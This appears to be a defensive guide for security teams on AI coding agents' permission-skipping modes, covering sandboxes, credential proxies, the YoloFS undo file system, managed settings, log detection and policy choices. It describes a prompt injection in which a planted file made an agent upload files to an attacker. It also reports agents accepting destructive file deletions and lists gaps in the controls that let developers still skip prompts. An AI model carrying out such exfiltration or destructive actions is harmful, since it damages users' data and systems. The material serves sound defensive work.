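Data can still leave a sandbox through an approved network address. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file in a Claude Cowork folder could make the agent upload other files from that folder to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The company now treats approving an address as permission to use everything that address offers. For example, a team that approves GitHub so the agent can download code may also be allowing it to publish code there.

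The proxy built into Claude Code's sandbox checks the name a program gives for its destination but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so malicious code may be able to disguise where the data is going. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but the team has to install and maintain its security certificates.

A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent pushes code to GitHub, the proxy checks that the destination is the permitted branch and then adds the real token. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available only while the environment installs its software, then removes them before the agent starts.

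Hiding a credential from the agent makes it harder to steal, but the agent may still be able to misuse it. If a proxy adds an administrator's token to every request, it will also add the token to a request to delete the database. The token needs narrow rights, or the proxy needs to reject requests that the task doesn't require.

### A container with a deployment token

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to update an online shop and runs it in bypass mode inside a container. The container can write to the project folder on the developer's laptop. It also holds a deployment token that can publish a new version of the shop or delete anything in the company's hosting account. The firewall allows connections to the model's provider, a public package registry and the hosting company. The developer then removes the token and blocks the hosting company's address.

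| What is at risk | With the token | Without the token |
|---|---|---|
| Project files, including unsaved work and version history | The agent can delete or corrupt them | No change |
| The live shop and its database | The agent can break or delete them | Out of the agent's reach |
| Backups in the hosting account | The agent can delete them | Out of the agent's reach |
| Source code and any passwords in the project | The agent can leak them through an approved address | Fewer addresses, but still possible |
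| The agent's login to the model's provider | Malicious code in the container can steal it | No change |
| The rest of the laptop | Safe at first, but a changed project script may run there later | No change |

Removing the token protects the customers, who would suffer most from a mistake, and simplifies the firewall. But the developer can no longer ask the agent to publish the update. A separate job can publish it with its own token after somebody reviews the code, although a bug the reviewer misses will still reach the shop.

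The package registry is a risk in both cases. The agent can install a malicious package, and the package's scripts can then read everything in the container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a dev container without its sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's own login, so it recommends running Codex this way only for trusted projects. An internal copy of the registry that allows only downloads of checked packages would reduce the risk.

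Before starting, the developer should also check the project for passwords. Anthropic warns that files such as `.env` often contain them, so even read-only access to the code can expose a credential. Removing the deployment token does little to protect it if a copy remains in one of those files.

The developer can protect the project by giving the container a copy and bringing back only the changes worth keeping. A partial alternative in Claude Cowork is a setting that lets the agent write to a folder but not delete from it. The agent could still overwrite a file with nonsense, and overwritten or corrupted files were slightly more common than deletions in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

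### A file system that can undo an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. The agent's later commands use the new version, so work continues normally. At the end, the user gets a list of every file the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. The agent can't make that decision.

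YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and tells the agent which files changed. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS checks access to sensitive files before allowing it. When a command tries to read a file such as a private key, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user to allow or deny access to that file. The user can save the answer as a rule that applies to any command that later tries to read the file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

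In the earlier `cargo build` example, YoloFS would pause the build when the malicious library tried to read the private key. If the library also changed the terminal's start-up files, the originals would stay intact until the user accepted the changes.

Version control offers some of this protection, but it misses files outside the project and files the developer has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete the version history. Linux's OverlayFS can also hold changes for review, but it doesn't separate the effects of individual commands, and it failed after about 50 snapshots in the researchers' tests.

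The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as cleaning up build files or checking code style, secretly deleted or overwrote other files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. One of these tasks ran a deployment script that deleted the source folder after copying it.

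The original files were safe in all 11 tasks until the user accepted the changes. But the researchers didn't test whether people would reject the three harmful sets of changes that Claude Code had accepted. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so two missing files were easy to notice. In a separate speed test based on work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS had more than 100,000 files to save at the end. Nobody would read a list that long, and approving it without looking creates the same problem as approving permission prompts without reading them.

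On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the average number of times a user had to respond from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS didn't interrupt people less than a good sandbox does. But YoloFS can reverse damage inside the project, where Codex's sandbox lets the agent write freely.

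In the Linux kernel test, YoloFS was about as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 seconds longer to save the files.

YoloFS is free to download, but it runs only on certain versions of Linux and covers only files. An agent could still send out a password stored in the project, so a team would need network limits as well. If the agent deletes rows from a remote database, YoloFS cannot restore them.

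## What can a security team enforce, and where should it allow skipping?

A security team can block bypass mode in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Snowflake's CoCo through managed settings, which an organisation installs centrally and its users can't override. Each product's block leaves gaps, and none works on machines or in tools the company doesn't manage. A workable policy bans bypass mode wherever an agent can reach production systems and allows it in disposable containers that hold no valuable credentials.

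### Why developers and security teams disagree

Skipping permission prompts immediately spares a developer the interruptions. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

These losses are rare, and the security team often can't foresee them. At PocketOS, nobody knew that a token for managing web addresses could also delete the production database. The security team has to answer for such a loss but gets little credit for preventing one.

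Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had this conflict before auto mode existed. Its engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous to allow. One engineer, Kai Zhou, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and left anything sensitive for a person to review. Zhou abandoned the project when Anthropic released auto mode. Other engineers who are banned from skipping prompts and have no faster alternative may build something less careful.

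### Turning off bypass mode in Claude Code

As of September 2026, administrators could turn off bypass mode by setting `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"` in managed settings, according to Anthropic. This should also restore plan mode's block on edits, which stops working only where bypass mode is available. Another setting, `permissions.disableAutoMode`, removes auto mode.

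A team that turns off both modes depends on its developers to read the prompts, but Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Turning off auto mode therefore suits a small group that works on sensitive systems and reviews each action carefully, but is a poor choice for a whole engineering department.

Blocking bypass mode doesn't remove developers' own allow rules, and a developer who has allowed every shell command has little need for the flag. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes a setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users, projects and the command line. Build scripts that list their approved commands on the command line would then stop working until an administrator adds those commands to the managed settings. The setting also disables developers' deny rules, so administrators should copy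 any that developers rely on into the managed settings.

Companies can deliver these settings from Anthropic's online console, as a file in a system folder, or through mobile device management (MDM), software for configuring company laptops. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* recommends MDM or a similar system for stronger security, because the operating system can stop users from changing the settings file.

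Delivering settings through several methods at once can cancel a block. Suppose one administrator blocks bypass mode in a file on every laptop, and a colleague later sets a default model in the online console. By default, Claude Code applies the console settings and ignores most of the file. The block on bypass mode isn't among Anthropic's listed exceptions, so developers could use the mode again without seeing a warning. From version 2.1.242, administrators can set `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"`, which applies the strictest value for blocks like this one.

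The delivery method also has to suit the kind of session. Claude Code doesn't fetch console settings when it runs through an outside cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, so laptops set up that way need their settings delivered through MDM or a file. Sessions on Anthropic's own cloud machines can't read a laptop's settings, but they don't offer bypass mode either.

Administrators can run `/status` on one machine before a wider rollout to see the source of its managed settings. In version 2.1.242 and later, the command also shows which sources Claude Code skipped.

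### Codex's requirements

Codex separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session. A ban on skipping permissions therefore belongs in the requirements. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* gave an example that permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes and only the `untrusted` and `on-request` approval policies.

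This example blocks `--yolo`, but it also blocks the `never` approval policy inside a sandbox, which is a much safer way to work without prompts. To allow this, a team can restrict the sandbox modes and leave the approval policy open. If a user then asks for full access, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies them.

Administrators can also require Auto-review and add their own instructions for the reviewer, such as a list of trusted internal addresses. Their command rules can make Codex ask for approval before running a command or forbid the command, but can't approve it. They can also stop Codex from reading files such as private keys, and Codex then keeps its sandbox on to enforce this. On Windows, unless Codex runs in Microsoft's Linux subsystem, the restriction covers Codex's file tools but not shell commands.

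OpenAI describes cloud delivery of requirements as "best-effort". If Codex has no valid saved copy and can't download a new one, it starts without the cloud requirements. A team can reduce this risk by installing the same requirements on each machine, because Codex uses local requirements for anything the cloud version doesn't set.

### Gemini CLI, Copilot and CoCo

Google blocks YOLO mode for enterprise users by default. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls*, as of May 2026, calls this block Strict Mode and says users can't override it on their own machines. Administrators can also set `disableYoloMode` in a system settings file, according to Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise*. This setting is weaker because a user with enough rights can edit the file, and an environment variable can point Gemini CLI to a different one. Google suggests a start-up script that always selects the company's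 file.

GitHub introduced its control in June and extended it to the Copilot desktop app a month later (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Deploy managed Copilot settings via MDM in VS Code and CLI* (2026) announced delivery through MDM, so the settings apply however a developer signs in. The control doesn't cover Copilot's cloud agent.

The control also leaves a gap in the terminal program. It blocks `--yolo` and `--allow-all`, but according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, it doesn't block narrower flags such as `--allow-all-tools` and `--allow-all-paths`. Developers at a company that relies on this setting alone could therefore still skip most prompts.

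VS Code shows users when an administrator has disabled a permission level, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The editor also offers "Assisted permissions", in which a language model checks each tool call and the user decides on any it doesn't approve. A company can offer this level to developers who lose the "Allow all" option.

CoCo's managed settings file controls the bypass flag through `dangerouslyAllowAll`, which is false unless an administrator changes it. As of November 2026, Snowflake said this part of the file applied to both the terminal program and the desktop app. But Snowflake describes the setting only in terms of the command-line flag, so a team should test whether it also removes Bypass Approvals from the desktop app.

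Snowflake also describes `onlyAllow`, its list of permitted tools, in two conflicting ways. In one description, CoCo blocks all unlisted tools. In the other, it permits them when the default mode is "allow". Setting the default mode to "deny" avoids the ambiguity.

| Product | Setting | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Bypass mode | Developers' own allow rules | Anthropic, September 2026 |
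| Codex | `allowed_sandbox_modes`, `allowed_approval_policies` | Full access and `never`, including `--yolo` | Everything, if cloud delivery fails and the machine has no local copy | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Strict Mode or `disableYoloMode` | YOLO mode | With `disableYoloMode`, changes by users with enough rights | Google, May and August 2026 |
| Copilot | `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | `--yolo` and `--allow-all`; global auto-approve in VS Code; "Allow all" in the app | Narrower flags such as `--allow-all-tools` | GitHub, undated |
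| CoCo | `dangerouslyAllowAll` set to false | The bypass flag | Approvals that users have saved | Snowflake, November 2026 |

Cursor, Antigravity and Warp also let users skip prompts. Before approving any of them, a team should check whether its administrators can turn that option off in the version it plans to install.

### What managed settings can't reach

A developer with administrator rights on a laptop can edit its managed settings. MDM software can restore them on a schedule, but the developer's edits may remain in effect until the next restore. Anthropic notes that its managed settings apply only to Claude Code. A developer who is blocked there can install another agent or use an unmanaged personal computer.

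A mistake in the settings file can also remove the protection. If the file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code ignores all of it and reports an error, whereas CoCo applies a restrictive fallback. Claude Code has similar fallbacks for some individual settings, but Anthropic's list of them doesn't include the block on bypass mode, so administrators should test that block after every change.

Old versions can lack the controls, so administrators can set a minimum version for Claude Code and CoCo's terminal program. For CoCo, the minimum should be at least 1.0.25, which fixed the flaw that let commands run outside the sandbox.

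Managed settings are most useful against accidental and casual use of bypass mode, but they can also stop malicious code from starting an approved agent in that mode, as the malware in the Nx attack did. For unmanaged machines, the company has to limit the credentials themselves. A database role without deletion rights can't delete the orders, whichever computer or agent uses it.

### Finding bypass mode in logs and files

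A security team can look for bypass mode in three kinds of record. One is the log of the full command line of each program that starts on a company's machines, which many companies already keep. Searching these logs finds most uses of a flag. An alias such as `clauded` doesn't hide the flag, because the terminal replaces the alias with the full command before Claude Code starts.

These logs don't record a mode that someone turns on after the session starts, as a CoCo user can by typing `/bypass`. A saved default or a button in an editor doesn't appear on the command line either, so the team also has to check settings files.

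| Product | Text to search for in process logs | Saved setting to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, `bypassPermissions` | `permissions.defaultMode` in the user's settings file |
| Codex | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, `--yolo`, `danger-full-access` | `sandbox_mode` in `config.toml` |
| Gemini CLI | `--yolo`, `--approval-mode=yolo` | None; users can't save YOLO mode as a default |
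| Copilot | `--yolo`, `--allow-all`, `--allow-all-tools`, `--allow-all-paths` | `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` in VS Code |
| CoCo CLI | `--bypass`, `--dangerously-allow-all-tool-calls` | `dangerouslyAllowAll` in `permissions.json` |

A match may come from an approved container, so it is more useful to alert when the flag appears on a machine that holds production credentials. The program that started the agent also matters. Developers ordinarily start it from a terminal, but a package installer that starts Claude Code with the flag should trigger an investigation, because the malicious Nx packages did this.

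The third kind of record is telemetry, the data an agent sends to a central server about its own activity. In Codex, the record for each new conversation includes the sandbox mode and approval policy, and later records show whether a user or a setting approved each tool call. Telemetry is better evidence than a command line because it covers settings files as well as flags. But as of March 2026, OpenAI left telemetry off by default, and the terminal program couldn't send it when its network access was off.

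A vendor's compliance service may not include all of these records. The security company PromptArmor says in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that OpenAI's compliance service doesn't cover Codex on developers' own machines. It adds that administrators turn on telemetry through a managed default, which users can change during a session, so it suggests adding a hook to the requirements. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* says that Anthropic's service doesn't record every command or file that Claude Code uses on a laptop, and recommends combining it with Claude Code's telemetry and with device and network logs.

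Attackers can also target these logs, because tool calls and their results may contain passwords or customer data. A team should therefore limit read access to the logs and delete them after a set period. CoCo keeps its logs and session files on the user's machine by default, so investigators may have to collect them before the user deletes or moves them.

### How Gusto and Garner Health changed their settings

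Anthropic presents Gusto and Garner Health as successful users of auto mode. Because Anthropic sells the product and chose both customers, these accounts show how a company can change its settings but are weak evidence that the change reduced harm.

Gusto didn't want engineers who were tired of permission prompts to switch to bypass mode. Chad Kunsman, who works on its cloud systems, told Vorwerck that he wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk of a bad instruction getting through. He now uses auto mode for most work, but when he changes production infrastructure, he switches to `acceptEdits` mode and checks each tool call by hand.

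Gusto reports that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions after mid-May 2026, but doesn't say how many of the blocked actions were harmful. Anthropic takes the figure as evidence that auto mode's reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone could produce it. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, if each session sent 26 harmless calls to the reviewer, about 10% of sessions would have at least one false alarm.

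Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its staff had been maintaining lists of approved commands by hand, and Claude Code still rejected many of their combined commands. Vorwerck doesn't describe the change as a move away from bypass mode, so the case shows that a company can change everyone's default centrally, but not that this persuades people to give up the flag.

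Gusto, Garner and Nuro all kept other controls. Gusto sends its MCP traffic through a proxy that restricts which tools the agent can use. Garner's platform manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and he says the rollout would have been very dangerous without telemetry. Nuro's engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands. A company that copied only the auto mode setting would have less protection than any of them.

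### Four policies for the flag

Some companies ban the flag entirely. Everyone can understand a ban, administrators can enforce it, and auditors can check it. It also suits the many companies that don't know which credentials are on their developers' laptops. But if permission prompts are the only alternative, many developers will approve them without reading them or write broad allow rules, leaving the company little better protected than before.

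Others could allow the flag only in isolation, which is the condition that Anthropic and OpenAI set. This keeps the flag available for long unattended tasks, where it is most useful. But someone has to build and maintain the containers, and managed settings have to differ between machines. Anthropic's online console can't yet apply different policies to different groups, according to an undated page. A team can instead block bypass mode on laptops through MDM and leave the block out of the container's own settings file. The team should also supply the container, because a developer who builds one may include a home folder that contains credentials.

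Making automatic review the default takes less effort, and most developers will probably accept it because it removes most prompts. Automatic review is a better check than an inattentive person, but it is weak when a request is ambiguous. Developers can still choose bypass mode despite the default, so the company has to block that mode where it matters.

The argument for letting developers choose is that they know the task, the project and how serious a mistake would be. This is reasonable for someone working alone on a hobby project, who would bear any loss. In a company, the loss usually falls on customers and colleagues. Developers may also not know what their credentials can do, as the PocketOS case shows.

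Official guidance favours limiting access. OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It recommends giving the model only the permissions it needs, having the connected systems check those permissions, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It advises designers to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

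OWASP's advice on approval fits poorly with a policy of prompting for everything. People miss more as the number of prompts grows, so a company that wants them to judge high-impact actions properly should give them few other prompts.

### Comparing expected losses

A team can compare these policies by estimating the loss each would allow in a year. It multiplies the number of harmful actions agents attempt by the share that gets past the check (the miss rate) and by the average loss per missed action.

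The attempt counts and dollar amounts below are invented for illustration. The miss rates for people and for the reviewer on obvious commands come from Anthropic's tester study, and the rate for ambiguous requests comes from Ji and colleagues. "No check" means every attempt succeeds.

| Setup | Attempts per year | Miss rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with production access, no check | 10 | 100% | $50,000 | $500,000 |
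| Same laptop, a person answers prompts | 10 | 86.4% | $50,000 | $432,000 |
| Same laptop, automatic reviewer, obvious commands | 10 | 11% | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Same laptop, automatic reviewer, ambiguous requests | 10 | 81% | $50,000 | $405,000 |
| Container without production credentials, no check | 10 | 100% | $2,000 | $20,000 |

In this example, the container has the lowest expected loss even though nothing checks the agent's actions, because each success does much less damage. The reviewer on the laptop would need a miss rate of 4% to match it. If somebody put a production token in the container, the loss per success could return to $50,000 and the advantage would disappear.

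The example also suggests why developers resist prompts. Answering them prevents $68,000 of losses a year, but if 200 developers each spent ten minutes a day on prompts over 220 working days, at $80 an hour, they would use about $587,000 of working time. Prompts would be easier to justify at a company where a single deletion could cost millions.

Teams should treat such estimates with caution. The number of attempts can change, because developers may give an agent longer and riskier tasks once the prompts are gone, and attackers may target companies with weak controls. A low average can also include a small chance of a loss that would close the company. If such a loss is possible, the team should remove the agent's access to the system involved, however low the expected loss appears.

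### A policy for five common settings

The table applies these comparisons to five settings.

| Setting | Allow skipping? | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with production access | No | Managed settings that block bypass mode, automatic review for routine work, and a person's approval for production changes |
| Sandboxed laptop without production access | Only for actions inside the sandbox | Limits on files and network addresses, no retries outside the sandbox, and no access to stored keys |
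| Disposable container | Yes | No production credentials, a short list of network addresses, a copy of the project, and review before anyone uses the result |
| Automated build on outside contributions | No | A fixed list of commands, a disposable machine, and no secrets or rights to publish |
| Data warehouse session | Only for reading | Locked read-only SQL or a restricted session scope, plus limits on sensitive tables |

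On the production laptop, most of the risk comes from the credentials. If the developer moves them to a separate account or machine, the laptop can follow the more permissive rules in the second row.

On the sandboxed laptop, `workspace-write` with `never` is enough for Codex. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests Manual mode with the sandbox's auto-allow option, which runs sandboxed commands without prompts. Bypass mode would be a mistake with this setup because the sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file tools or MCP servers. Developers using either product should save their work often, since the agent can still damage the project.

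An automated build needs a stricter policy when strangers can submit code to it. A contributor can plant instructions for the agent in a file or change the tests that the build runs. Even an agent that is allowed to run only `npm test` can therefore run a stranger's code, so the machine must hold no secrets. Anthropic's `dontAsk` mode suits these builds.

In a data warehouse, an analyst who only needs to query data can skip permission prompts if the agent's SQL access is locked to read-only. The agent could still send salaries or customer records to the model's provider, so the database role also needs limits on which tables it can read. An analyst who needs to delete test orders can keep the agent in a restricted scope and run the final `DELETE` by hand. If the agent must run the deletion itself, CoCo should require approval before each SQL write, and the analyst should check how many rows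 match before the deletion runs.
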